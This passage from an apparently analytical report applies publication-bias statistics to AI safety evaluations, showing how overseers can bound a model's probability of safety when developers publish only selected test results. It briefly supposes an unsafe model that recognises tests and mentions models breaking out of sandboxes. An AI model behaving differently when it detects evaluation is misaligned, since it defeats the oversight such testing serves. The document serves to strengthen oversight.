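The assumption that all models have the same true margin matters just as much. If the true margins vary between models with a standard deviation of 1, an average margin of −0.2 and a weight of 9% fit the same table. The typical model would then exceed the harm limit. Exact margins, instead of three bands, would help to separate these explanations, but only with many reports. *A General Linear Model for Estimating Effect Size in the Presence of Publication Bias* (Vevea and Hedges, 1995) lets the true effect depend on known features of each study, so that the analyst is less likely to mistake a difference between kinds of study for selection. An overseer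 could include the developer, the type of test and the presence of safeguards as features, but each one leaves less data for the other estimates.

### Heckman's two equations and the Copas model

Weight functions tie publication to the result itself. The economist James Heckman took a different approach in *Sample Selection Bias as a Specification Error* (1979), where the cause of selection may be something that the analyst can't see, such as a developer's private knowledge of how well its model behaves. His model has one equation for the score and another for publication:

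score = prediction from known features + e

the score is published if an index of known features + u is above 0

The unexplained parts, e and u, follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, tests with surprisingly good scores are also surprisingly likely to be published. The average published score is then:

prediction + ρ × σ × λ

Here σ is the standard deviation of e, and the analyst calculates λ from the chance of publication. λ is 0.20 when that chance is 90% and 0.80 when it is 50%, so the bias grows as publication becomes less likely.

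To estimate ρ reliably, the analyst needs an instrument, a variable that affects whether a result appears but not how good it is. Suppose that page limits leave room for 90% of results at one conference and 50% at another, and that the models tested are otherwise alike. The published scores average 70 at the first conference and 76 at the second. The average rises by 6 as λ rises by 0.60, so ρ × σ is about 10. Extrapolating to λ = 0, where every result appears, gives a true average of 68. With a single conference, the analyst would have only one average and could estimate ρ × σ only by assuming that the errors are normal.

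Heckman's method also needs a row for every test, including unpublished ones, but it doesn't need the unpublished scores. A good test inventory could supply these rows. In ordinary meta-analysis nobody has such a list, and the Copas model, named after the statistician John Copas, adapts Heckman's idea to work without one. It keeps the correlated errors but makes the chance of publication depend on a study's standard error, so that large studies are more likely to be published.

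The published studies seldom determine how strongly publication depends on precision, so the analyst tries a range of strengths. *Aerobic exercise improves episodic memory in late adulthood* describes one stopping rule, in which the analyst gradually strengthens the assumed dependence until a test no longer detects significant selection in what remains. This rule is sensible, but with few studies the test may detect nothing because it has low power. *Improving the error rates of the Begg and Mazumdar test* cites a warning by Rücker and colleagues that the Copas model and trim-and-fill may both fail to remove all of the bias.

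### Repeating the published tests

One of the two methods in Andrews and Kasy's *Identification of and Correction for Publication Bias* (2019) estimates the chance of publication from a collection of studies with different standard errors. It assumes that the true effects are unrelated to the standard errors, so it fails in the same circumstances as a funnel plot, for instance when researchers choose larger samples for effects that they expect to be small.

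The other method uses replications. It suits AI better because outsiders can often repeat a test cheaply. If the original test and the repeat are equally accurate and nobody selects the results, a pass followed by a failure should be as common as a failure followed by a pass. Any imbalance comes from selection of the original results.

Suppose that developers run 200 evaluations with the error rates of the running example, and that half of the models are safe. If every evaluation were repeated, about 30 would give a pass and then a failure, and about 30 a failure and then a pass. If developers publish every pass and a fifth of their failures, outsiders who repeat all the published evaluations will find about 30 passes followed by failures and about 6 failures followed by passes. Dividing 6 by 30 shows that a failure is 20% as likely to be published as a pass. This calculation needs no assumption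 about how many models are safe.

The outsiders have to repeat the same test on the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, and report every repeat. They also need many repeats, since only pairs in which the published result and the repeat disagree are informative. If developers publish no failures, every such pair is a published pass with a failed repeat, which correctly implies that the weight for failures is close to zero. Outsiders still can't use this method to learn how many tests went unpublished, because a developer that withholds passes and failures equally often creates no imbalance between the two kinds of disagreement.

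### Averaging over several models of selection

An analyst who can't choose between these models can average over them using RoBMA, the method described in *Robust Bayesian Meta-Analysis* (Maier, Bartoš and Wagenmakers, 2023). RoBMA fits versions with and without a real effect, with and without variation between studies, and with and without selection. It then weights each version by its prior probability and by how well it predicted the published results. A later extension added versions in which the effect depends on the standard error.

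In the safety-margin example, the counts of 10, 50 and 40 would be about 200 times less probable if developers published everything, even with the most favourable true margin, than if they published a quarter of their failures. Averaging would therefore give almost no weight to the explanation without selection. But the explanation with a margin of 0.5 and the one with an average of −0.2 fit the counts equally well. An overseer who started with even odds between them would end near even odds, with an averaged margin of about 0.15. The overseer could therefore be confident that developers had selected their results and still not know whether the typical model met the limit.

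RoBMA can fail when all its versions share a wrong assumption. Its standard versions tie selection to statistical significance or precision, but a developer may drop a result because it would embarrass it in the press.

### Antidepressant trials with a known denominator

Researchers can rarely check these methods, because they don't know what went unpublished. Trials submitted to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) are an exception. A company that wants the FDA to approve a drug must register all the trials it intends to use in support and report the results by methods it set out beforehand. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) searched for journal articles matching the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients.

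| FDA's judgement of the trial | Trials | Article agreed with the FDA | Article presented the trial as positive against the FDA's view | No article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

The journals reported 48 of 51 trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA's files contained 38 positive trials out of 74 (51%). The effect size (the difference between drug and placebo in standard deviations) was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA data. The journals inflated the benefit by 32% overall, and by 11% to 69% for individual drugs.

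Missing trials explain only part of this. In the FDA's figures, the average effect was 0.37 for published trials and 0.15 for unpublished ones. Leaving out the unpublished trials raised the estimate from 0.31 to 0.37, and selective reporting within the articles raised it further to 0.41. The 11 articles that conflicted with the FDA's view highlighted a favourable result that was not the main one planned, and nine of them omitted the planned result.

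A weight function doesn't correct that second kind of selection. Suppose a reader knew that 97% of positive trials and 39% of the others had led to an article, but took the 51 articles at face value, counting 48 as positive and 3 as not. Dividing 48 by 0.97 and 3 by 0.39 gives about 49 positive trials and 8 others. The reader would conclude that 86% of trials were positive, when only 51% were. AI developers can create the same problem by publishing results from an easier format of a test or under a more flattering measure, so an overseer has to check what each published score measured before estimating how many scores are missing.

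Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether authors and sponsors had failed to submit the missing trials or journals had rejected them. That question hardly arises for system cards, because the developer is also the publisher.

*Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* (Trinquart, Chatellier and Ravaud, 2012) tests two statistical corrections on the same trials by applying them to the published articles and comparing the results with the FDA data. The selection model assumes that less precise trials are less likely to be published and gives more weight to those that are. The regression model fits a line relating effects to standard errors, then extends it to a standard error of zero.

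| Drug | Published articles | Selection model | Regression model | FDA data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirtazapine | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.35 |
| Sertraline | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Escitalopram | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Fluoxetine | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.26 |
| Simple average of all 12 drugs | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

On average, the selection model removed about 70% of the inflation, while the regression model overcorrected badly. This is encouraging for selection models, but the result relied heavily on what the researchers assumed. They started with a guess that about 80% of the most precise trials and 40% of the least precise ones had been published, and the reporting bias in this set of trials was already known. The published articles alone showed little sign of that bias. When Trinquart and colleagues inspected the 12 funnel plots, none looked lopsided, although nearly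 a third of the trials were missing.

The errors for individual drugs are more worrying for an overseer. Every fluoxetine trial had appeared in a journal, yet the selection model lowered the drug's estimate below the FDA figure. For sertraline, where 60% of the trials were missing, the correction was too small. These errors arose because the model assumes that selection works similarly for all the drugs. An analysis that pooled AI developers would likewise correct too much for an open company and too little for a secretive one.

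Selection also changes over time. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four newer drugs. All 15 positive trials led to an article that agreed with the FDA, as did 7 of the 15 negative ones (47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs by the same count). Effect sizes were inflated by 0.05, half the 0.10 found for the older drugs. New rules on registering trials and reporting results came into force between the two periods, but the newer trials were also about three times as large. A correction based on the older drugs would have been too large for the newer ones.

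### Attempts on AI benchmark results

Researchers have begun to apply these ideas to AI, mostly to tests of general capability. Howe (2026), in *Heckman-Corrected Epistemic Uncertainty*, first tried Heckman's method on simulated data in which the selection was known. He measured how often 90% intervals contained the truth in regions where selection had hidden most of the data. When there was a strong hidden link between score and selection, the two-step procedure's corrected intervals contained the truth 88.9% of the time with an instrument and 40.3% without one.

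Without an instrument, a second way of fitting the model produced intervals that contained the truth much more often, 84.7% of the time, but only because they were very wide. Its central estimates were still far from the truth. It estimated the correlation between score and selection as 0.14 when the true value was 0.9.

Howe then fitted the model to real reports from Papers with Code, a site that collected benchmark results from machine-learning papers. For each task he made a panel, a table of methods against the eight datasets that papers reported most often. Many cells were blank because authors choose which datasets to report. No variable in the panels affected reporting without also affecting performance, and 8 of the 13 fits ended with a correlation of exactly 1 or −1, the limits that the model allows. This usually happens because the data can't determine the correlation.

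The other estimates didn't agree on the direction of selection. For one pair of image-recognition datasets the correlation was 0.87, which would mean that authors tended to report unexpectedly good results. For machine translation it was −0.90, which would mean the reverse. Howe presents these results as a caution about method, not as an estimate of selection. He suggests page limits and the release dates of datasets as possible instruments. Page limits seem better, since a newer dataset may also be harder, or less likely to have leaked into a model's training data.

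Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method to look for selection. They used 1,324 scores to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is an S-shaped function of α × (C − D) and equals 50% when capability matches difficulty. An analyst can use this scale to check whether models look more capable on some benchmarks than on others.

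Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks that at least one of eight leading developers had publicly reported with benchmarks that none of them had. If developers trained towards the reported benchmarks, or published only flattering scores, their models should look more capable on the reported ones. Using 19 benchmarks from 2024 or later, they found a gap of 0.12 units of capability. Leading models gain about 0.55 units a year, so the gap equals two or three months of progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. The p-values averaged 0.22 and ranged from 0.1 to 0.37, depending on which benchmark they used to align the two scales. They concluded that there was no statistically significant evidence of optimisation or strategic reporting.

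This is weak evidence that the problem is absent. If the gaps from random splits follow a bell curve, an average p-value of 0.22 implies that the observed gap would have needed to be about 0.2 to 0.25 units, or four to six months of progress, to reach significance. The test could therefore have detected a large industry-wide distortion but could easily have missed a moderate one.

It could also have missed a large distortion at one company. If one of eight developers with equal numbers of models had inflated its results by a full unit, nearly two years of progress, the average gap would have been only about 0.12. The data also include scores that Epoch AI, the research group behind most of the work, measured itself. These help estimate capability, but a developer's decision to withhold a figure doesn't affect them.

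In simulations, Long's selection model for records that show only the top scores, described in the last section, did no better than a simpler method on yes-or-no questions about progress. His intervals for when progress would level off contained the true time too rarely. Long reports the same weakness in a study of 25 simulated histories in *Frontier Inference Under Repeated Partial Reporting*, although the method estimated the latest gap between the leaders and the ceiling fairly well.

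Estimating selection from real records proved harder. Long (2026), in *Bayesian Inference and Decision Audits for Public Archives of Frontier AI Evaluations*, used the saved histories of public leaderboards such as LiveBench. His selection model failed to meet the pass marks he had set in advance for recovering known answers in simulations, predicting the archives, transferring to a record of human preferences and estimating its own uncertainty. He also constructed a final leaderboard of 1,000 systems that fits two different histories. Progress comes close to the ceiling at time 23 in one and at time 75 in the other, and it is impossible to tell from the final leaderboard alone which history produced it.

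### Why safety results are harder

These attempts used capability scores, which are about the best data AI offers for estimating selection. Ho and colleagues had about seven scores per model and excluded models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. A similar rule would exclude most releases from a safety analysis. In the SemiAnalysis count, fewer than 4% of large Chinese developers' releases had any safety results.

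Safety tests differ between developers. Two companies that both report a jailbreak rate may have used different attacks and different graders, and one may have switched its filters off. Some of the difference between their scores then comes from the tests, and analysts using a selection model could mistake it for a sign of missing results. They could correct for this if they had the prompts and grading rules. But Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*, argue that developers routinely withhold the materials needed to check their safety claims, and that the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible.

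Safety results also lack a common scale. Capability scores tend to rise together, so an analyst can use a model's mathematics and coding results to get some idea of how it would do on a science test that its developer left out, and then judge whether the omission looks suspicious. Safety results don't rise together so reliably. A model may refuse nearly every request for help with a weapon and still break out of a sandbox, so a good refusal rate is little help in predicting a missing sandbox result.

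An overseer who fits a selection model to safety results should expect a wide range of estimates for the disclosure rule and use the whole range when updating. In the weight-function example, 30 comparable results narrowed the relative chance of publishing a failure only to between 7% and 74%, and few developers publish that many. If the developer in the running example retests its model until it publishes something, a published pass raises the probability that the model is safe from 50% to 51.6% at the lower end of that range and to 62.6% at the upper end.

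## Bounds and decisions when the disclosure rule is unknown

An overseer with too few reports to estimate the disclosure rule can still work out what the published results imply under every rule that fits the known facts. This gives a range of conclusions about the model's safety, which is sometimes narrow enough to settle the decision.

### Worst-case bounds

The economist Charles Manski has worked on this approach, called partial identification, since 1989. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, splits the quantity of interest into an observed part and a missing part. For the share of tests that a model passed:

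pass share = (pass rate of published tests × share published) + (pass rate of missing tests × share missing)

Suppose the test inventory lists ten tests, the developer ran all of them, and its system card reports only four results, all passes. The model could have passed anywhere from none to all six of the unreported tests, so its overall pass rate is between 40% and 100%.

The width of the range equals the share of results that are missing. Running more tests doesn't narrow it if the developer publishes the same fraction of them. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, give an extreme case from a US election poll in May 2024. Among those who answered, 54.4% supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had answered. With no assumption about the rest, his support lay between 0.7% and 99.4%. Similarly, only 3.6%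 of large Chinese developers' releases had a published safety result, so a range for the share of their releases that meet some safety standard would be at least 96 points wide.

An analyst could get a single figure by assuming that the missing results resemble the published ones, which here would mean that the model passed everything. Under Manski's "Law of Decreasing Credibility", stronger assumptions make an inference less credible. This assumption would be hard to defend when the developer chooses what to publish.

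### How partial knowledge narrows the range

Each missing result the overseer learns narrows the range by ten points, whether it is a pass or a failure. If an outside tester confirms that the model passed two of the six missing tests, the range becomes 60% to 100%. If the tester instead confirms one failure, the range becomes 40% to 90%.

Assuming a limit on how much the missing results differ from the published ones, which Dominitz and Manski call a bounded-variation assumption, also narrows the range. Suppose a developer's withheld results for earlier models later came out, and their pass rate was never more than 50 percentage points below that of the published results. If the same holds now, the model passed at least half of the six missing tests, and its overall pass rate is between 70% and 100%. The assumption is only as reliable as the earlier record and the stability of the developer's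 habits.

Two sources can narrow the range further if they measure the same thing. Suppose an outside group runs ten comparable tests and publishes seven results, two passes and five failures. Its range is 20% to 50%. If the model's pass rate is the same on both sets of tests, and chance variation is small enough to ignore, that rate must lie between 40% and 50%, where the two ranges overlap. If the ranges did not overlap, the overseer would learn that the tests were not comparable.

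For measured scores, the number of attempts limits how much luck could have contributed. *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking* (2018) considers researchers who report only their best comparisons for a new algorithm, and proposes requiring a larger improvement than such selection alone could produce. If a model is exactly at its harm limit and the developer publishes the best four of ten equally noisy measurements, those four will beat the limit by 0.89 standard errors on average. An overseer should therefore require a clearly larger margin.

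All of this information comes from outside the published scores. Faridani shows that an overseer can't use the scores alone to put an upper limit on the damage from selective reporting if the true effects have no natural limit. A pass rate must fall between 0% and 100%, but the overseer still needs to know how many tests were run.

### The tipping point

Bounding the pass share doesn't usefully bound the probability that the model is safe. With the error rates of the running example and a 50% prior, six hidden passes would raise that probability to 99.8%, while six hidden failures would lower it to 0.001%. A tipping-point analysis is narrower in scope and calculates how many hidden failures it would take to overturn the conclusion.

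Each hidden failure multiplies the odds by 0.1. The second column of the table covers the case where the developer ran only the four published tests and the hidden tests that the model failed. The third covers the case where the developer ran all ten tests and the model passed the rest.

| Hidden failures | Safe, if nothing else is hidden | Safe, if the other hidden results are passes |
|---|---|---|
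| 0 | 92.9% | 99.8% |
| 1 | 56.6% | 97.0% |
| 2 | 11.5% | 62.9% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 8.2% |

In the second column, it takes two hidden failures to overturn the conclusion that the model is more likely safe than not, and in the third column it takes three. The overseer only has to judge whether that many hidden failures are plausible, given the inventory and the developer's record, and doesn't need to estimate how often the developer withholds results.

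The tipping point also depends on test quality. If an unsafe model recognises 80% of the tests, four passes raise the probability of safety to only 55%, and one hidden failure lowers it to 38%.

### Rosenthal's fail-safe number

Researchers who combine published studies have used a similar calculation for decades. *The “file drawer problem” and tolerance for null results* (Rosenthal, 1979) describes an extreme case in which journals contain the 5% of studies that found an effect by chance, while the other 95% sit in file drawers. Rosenthal's fail-safe number is the number of unpublished studies, averaging no effect, that would reduce the combined result to the threshold of statistical significance.

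If each study reports Z, its effect divided by its standard error, the combined score is the sum of the Z values divided by the square root of the number of studies. Setting this equal to 1.645, the usual one-sided cut-off, gives:

total studies needed = (sum of published Z values)² / 2.706

If ten published studies have an average Z of 2, their Z values sum to 20, so the total is about 148 and the fail-safe number is 138. A reader might reasonably doubt that 138 studies are hidden and accept the result.

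Scargle (1999), in *The "File-Drawer" Problem in Scientific Inference*, objects that hidden studies don't average zero if researchers hid them because of their results. He imagines 1,000 studies of an effect that doesn't exist, of which researchers publish only the 50 that reach significance. Those 50 have an average Z of about 2.06, and the fail-safe calculation implies that it would take about 78 hidden studies for each published one to make the combined result non-significant, when there are only 19. The hidden studies average only −0.11, but 950 of them add up to −103, which cancels the published total. A corrected formula by Iyengar and Greenhouse gives 11.4 hidden studies for each published one, which is below the actual 19 and so errs on the side of caution.

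The objection is decisive for safety tests because the worry there is that developers hide failures. In the example with an average Z of 2, ten hidden results averaging −2, far fewer than 138, would cancel the published ones. In Bayesian terms, a hidden result that favoured neither conclusion would have a likelihood ratio of 1, so no number of them would move the overseer from 92.9%. The tipping-point analysis avoids this mistake by counting hidden failures instead of neutral results.

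Fail-safe numbers are still used. *Single-Case Experimental Evidence on Social Problem-Solving Interventions for Individuals with Autism* reports a fail-safe number of 1,458, but notes that conventional checks for publication bias have limited sensitivity for studies of its kind.

### Turning a probability into a decision

Whether 92.9% is high enough depends on the loss from each kind of mistake. Suppose that releasing an unsafe model causes 20 times the loss of holding back a safe one, and that a correct decision causes none. If p is the probability that the model is safe, the expected loss is 20 × (1 − p) from releasing it and p from holding it back. Releasing it has the lower expected loss when p is above 20/21, or about 95.2%.

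Four fully reported passes fall short of this threshold. Five raise the probability to 96.1%, which justifies release, but if the developer had also hidden one failure, the probability would be 71.2%. The next table shows how many passes an overseer with a 50% prior would need for different costs.

| Cost of releasing an unsafe model, relative to holding back a safe one | Probability of safety needed | Passes needed, nothing hidden | Passes needed, one failure hidden |
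|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 4 |
| 5 | 83.3% | 3 | 7 |
| 20 | 95.2% | 5 | 9 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 8 | 11 |

An ordinary significance test ignores how much harm each mistake would do. Manski criticises medical researchers for fixing the chance of wrongly adopting a new treatment at 5%, and of wrongly rejecting it at 10% to 20%, regardless of that harm. Long likewise treats evaluating AI models under selective reporting as a choice of action with unequal losses rather than a hypothesis test.

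### When the range includes the threshold

Suppose the card shows five passes and the overseer can't rule out one hidden failure. The probability that the model is safe is 96.1% if there is no hidden failure and 71.2% if there is one, and the threshold for release lies between them. Averaging over the two possibilities justifies release only if the overseer, after reading the card, puts the chance of a hidden failure below 3.5%, and few outsiders could be that sure there isn't one.

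An overseer who can't defend any probability for the hidden failure can use one of two rules that Manski describes. Maximin chooses the option with the least bad worst case. If holding back a safe model counts as a loss of one unit, the expected loss could be as high as 5.75 units for release and at most 0.96 for holding, so the overseer holds. Minimax regret compares each option with the best one available in the same circumstances and chooses the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall. Releasing could be up to 5.04 units worse than holding, while holding could be at most 0.18 units worse than releasing, so the overseer again holds.

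The two rules can lead to different decisions. If the probability of safety lay between 95% and 99%, the decision under maximin would still be to hold the model back, because the worst-case expected loss is 1.00 for release and 0.99 for holding. The decision under minimax regret would be to release it, because the maximum regret is 0.79 for holding and only 0.05 for release. Minimax regret seems the better rule here, because under maximin a difference of 0.01 between the worst cases outweighs a large likely benefit from release.

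Minimax regret can also favour a limited release. Manski shows that when a planner can give different treatments to different people, the rule splits them between the options. In the case of five passes, it would give the model to about 3.5% of users. That makes sense for harms that grow with the number of users, such as bad medical advice. A small release also produces evidence. But it makes much less sense for hacking ability, because one skilled attacker among the 3.5% could do most of the damage. The limits would then have to be on what the model can do or who can use it.

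### What more information is worth

Before choosing, the overseer should consider whether more information could change the decision, because information that couldn't has no value. The value of information is the expected loss from deciding now minus the expected loss from deciding after learning it.

After four fully reported passes, the overseer's best choice is to hold the model back, at an expected cost of 0.93 units. The model would have a 92% chance of passing one more independent test, and the overseer would then release it. Running the test lowers the expected cost to 0.76 units, so it is worth doing if the test costs less than 0.17 units. If holding back a safe model would cost $10 million, the test is worth up to $1.7 million.

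Suppose the card shows five passes, and the overseer thinks there is a 20% chance that the developer hid one failure and an 80% chance that it hid nothing. The probability of safety is 91.1%, so the overseer holds. One new test has no value because even a pass would raise the probability only to 95.1%, just under the threshold. A truthful answer about whether the developer hid a failure would be worth 0.15 units, because 80% of the time it would allow the release. The overseer should therefore ask the developer before running a new test, provided that someone can verify the answer. If nobody can, two new passes would be enough to allow the release.

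Asking for data also helps because, as Manski observes in *Econometrics for credible policy choice under uncertainty*, better data can ease the choice between a weak conclusion and a doubtful assumption, though they cannot remove it.

### Does worst-case reasoning condemn every model?

A developer could object that no inventory is complete, so an overseer who counts every gap as a failure will never approve anything. With four passes and six gaps, the probability of safety would be 0.001%. Publishing a fifth pass would raise it only to 0.02%, so publishing would seem pointless. The statistician William Cochran had similar doubts. He helped propose a worst-case treatment of missing survey answers in 1954 but later considered the resulting errors too large to be useful.

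The objection holds for an overseer who stops at the worst case. Dominitz and Manski use "nihilist" for someone who disregards credible information when making decisions, but they deny that the worst case is nihilistic when researchers know little about why data are missing. The worst case is a starting point that the overseer should narrow with whatever evidence is available.

Some conclusions hold even under worst-case analysis. *Assessing robustness to worst case publication bias using a simple subset meta-analysis* (Mathur, 2024) describes a method that discards every study with a significant favourable result and averages the rest. If favourable studies were three times as likely to be published, an analyst would correct for this by giving the others three times the weight. Discarding the favourable studies is the extreme version of this correction. In a sample of meta-analyses from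 several sciences, the worst-case estimate kept its direction 66% of the time, and in 25% its confidence interval also excluded zero effect.

Individual cases differ widely. In 99 trials of atraumatic needles (designed to cause less injury) for spinal punctures, the risk of headache relative to conventional needles was 0.50 with all the trials and 0.71 in the worst case, which is still a benefit. For a class of cancer drugs, the corresponding figure for disease progression rose from 0.82 to 1.03, which no longer shows a benefit. In *The puzzling relationship between multi-laboratory replications and meta-analyses of the published literature*, the same method reduced the average effect in 13 meta-analyses from 0.39 to 0.17. Mathur's method needs some unfavourable results, so an overseer can't apply it to a system card that lists only passes.

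Estimating the worst case from data can also make it less severe. *Beyond Publication-Bias Detection* (2026) notes that critics can dismiss a worst case as unrealistic when the analyst simply chose it. It proposes using the most severe selection within the confidence interval estimated from the published studies. In the earlier example of 100 published safety results, failures were at least 13% as likely as passes to be published. If developers published every pass, there would be at most about seven unpublished failures for each published one.

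Counting missing results as failures rewards developers for publishing. A developer with nine passes and one failure would reach 97.0% by publishing all ten results, enough for release at a cost ratio of 20. If it published only four passes, the overseer would assume that the other six tests were failures. Proving that a test was never run also helps, since removing one assumed failure multiplies the odds by ten. The policy penalises a developer that has a safe model but can't prove which tests it didn't run, which is a reason to relax the worst-case assumption when a missing test was probably never run.

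### What a written assessment should contain

An overseer should write the judgement down in a form that others can check. The table shows an assessment for the running example, with an inventory of ten tests.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Safety claim | The model version, use and harm threshold |
| Prior | 50%, with reasons |
| Likelihood ratios | 1.9 for a pass and 0.1 for a failure, assuming independent tests |
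| Test inventory | Five published passes, five tests unknown |
| Assumed disclosure rule | The developer ran only the five tests it published |
| Probability of safety | 96.1% |
| Losses and threshold | 20 to 1, so release needs more than 95.2% |
| Tipping point | One hidden failure, which would give 71.2% |
| Decision | Hold until the developer shows that it ran no other tests |

The assumed disclosure rule is usually the weakest part of the assessment, so the assessment should also give the probability of safety under other plausible rules. *Adjusting for Publication Bias in Meta-Analysis* (2016) similarly recommends using selection models mainly to explore how estimates change with different kinds and degrees of selection, and less to produce a single corrected estimate.

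Developers could supply much of the information needed for the assessment. Barnett and Thiergart propose that regulators require developers to publish and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations, except where publication would be dangerous, and that outside experts review the justifications. Regulators could halt development if the list of assumptions were missing or inadequate. The justifications would help the overseer set the likelihood ratios. A statement of which tests the developer ran and how it chose which ones to publish would supply the inventory and the disclosure rule.

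A reader who disagrees with the overseer can then change one entry and recalculate. If the losses were 10 to 1 instead of 20 to 1, for example, the threshold would drop to 90.9%. Four fully reported passes would be enough for release, but five published passes with one hidden failure still would not.

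## Publication terms that make results stronger evidence

The written assessment above ended with a decision to hold the model until its developer showed that it had run no other tests. This is hard to show after testing has finished, because the developer can't prove that no other results exist. It is easier if the developer and outsiders agree on publication terms before testing begins. These terms make a published pass stronger evidence of safety because the developer is less likely to have picked it from a larger set of results, although the test itself is no better at telling safe models from unsafe ones.

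The four-pass example shows roughly how much more. Suppose again that the developer either ran four tests and reported them all, or ran ten and reported only four passes.

| Chance, before the card appears, that the developer picks its results | Probability of safety after four passes |
|---|---|
| 50% | 67.1% |
| 10% | 85.7% |
| 2% | 91.3% |
| 0% | 92.9% |

An agreement that lowers the chance of selective publication from 50% to 10% can raise belief in the model's safety by more than 18 percentage points with no extra tests. Lowering that chance from 2% to zero adds less than two points, so the terms can be useful even if they don't rule out selective publication entirely.

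### Registering tests and pass marks

A developer registers a test by filing a plan with an outside body before running the test. The plan lists the model version, the test, the number of runs, the measure, and the score that will count as a failure. If the developer doesn't publish a result, readers can see that it is missing.

Registration also stops the developer from changing the measure. Suppose it scores a model on three independent measures with the error rates of the running example, and reports one that the model passed. An unsafe model passes at least one of the three 87.5% of the time, and a safe model almost always does, so the reported pass raises the probability of safety from 50% to only 53.3%. If the developer had named that measure in advance, the same pass would have raised it to 65.5%.

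The plan should also set the pass mark before the developer sees the score. A developer that sets it afterwards can choose a mark the model just passes, and safe and unsafe models would then pass equally often. The plan should also say how the developer will judge a borderline case. Anthropic had a numerical threshold for Mythos 5.2's effect on its research, but the verdict still depended on whether one applied the threshold to the effect one "observes" or the effect one "expects".

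Registration protects much less against selective reporting in AI than in medicine, because an AI developer can privately run many tests overnight and register only those that its model passes. A drug company can't secretly run a trial on thousands of patients to find out whether the public one will succeed. Registration therefore works best for tests that the developer can't run beforehand. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes two attempts to create such tests. The industry consortium MLCommons runs its AILuminate benchmark privately and keeps reserve sets of prompts so that it can rotate them. Google DeepMind staff describe an arrangement in which Google can't see the evaluator's prompts.

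### Heart trials before and after registration

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by one US government institute. None of the 30 trials published before 2000 had registered their main outcome in advance, and 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on that outcome. All 25 trials published later had registered theirs, and only 2 (8%) found a significant benefit.

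The later trials also suggest how registration could have had this effect. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than their main outcome. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, they could have presented those trials as successes.

But other things besides registration changed around 2000. Ordinary treatment for heart disease had improved, which left less room for a new drug to help, and researchers may have found the most effective drugs first. Kaplan and Irvin checked whether industry sponsorship or the use of a placebo could explain the fall, and neither did. Registration probably accounts for part of it, but a comparison of two periods can't show how much.

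Sponsors often break the rules, too. *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, 2020) followed 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to post results within a year. Sponsors posted results on time for 41% of the trials, and at all for 64%. The US Food and Drug Administration could fine late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not yet fined anyone. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked 67 trials in five leading journals against their plans and found that 58 had discrepancies serious enough to need a published correction.

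Both groups could count the violations only because the plans were public. Even if sponsors often violate their registered plans, readers can learn from the register how many results to expect, which most readers of a system card don't know.

### Complete logs and results that nobody can withdraw

A developer can also keep a log of every test run and commit to it cryptographically. It runs the log through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short code, and publishes the code immediately. The log itself can stay private. Nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same code, so an auditor who later sees the log can recalculate the code and check whether anyone has altered the log since the code was published.

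A log that says only "pass" or "fail" is easy to guess from its code, so the developer adds a long random number to the log before calculating the code. Each entry can also include the previous entry's code, so that deleting one failure would change every later code.

The commitment proves that nobody has changed the log, but not that the log was complete or true to begin with. A developer could run a test on another machine and never record it, or keep two logs and show the better one. Ruling this out requires every run to pass through something the developer doesn't control. For example, if an outside body holds the answer key and does the scoring, it can count each attempt itself.

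The Open LLM Leaderboard was Hugging Face's public ranking of openly available language models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) reports that its operators ran every evaluation with public code. Once someone had submitted a model, its results became public and nobody could change them, a rule meant to discourage selective reporting. The leaderboard had evaluated 4,576 models by March 13, 2025, when it stopped taking submissions because its six benchmarks no longer tested what newer models could do.

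Kearns found incomplete results for 181 of the models. The gaps had no apparent relation to a model's size, publication date or overall performance, as expected if they were accidental, so an analyst can drop these models with little risk of bias. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, companies could choose not to publish the scores of variants they rejected.

The rule still fixed only the number of submissions, not the number of attempts. Because the code was public, a developer could have privately run the benchmarks on ten variants and submitted the best. An overseer of safety tests would want both the leaderboard's publication rule and prompts that developers can't see.

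### Announcing that a review took place

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* warns that announcing a review without publishing its findings could create a false sense of security if readers take participation as a sign that the developer's practices are adequate. Announcements alone are no evidence of safety, but they help readers interpret the published reviews, because readers then know how many reviews were done in total.

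Suppose a developer publishes four favourable outside reviews, each with the error rates of the running example, and has promised to announce every review when it starts. If it announced four, the probability that the model is safe is 92.9%. If it announced five and blocked the last one, the answer depends on why developers block reviews:

- If they block only unfavourable ones, the fifth was a failure and the probability is 56.6%.
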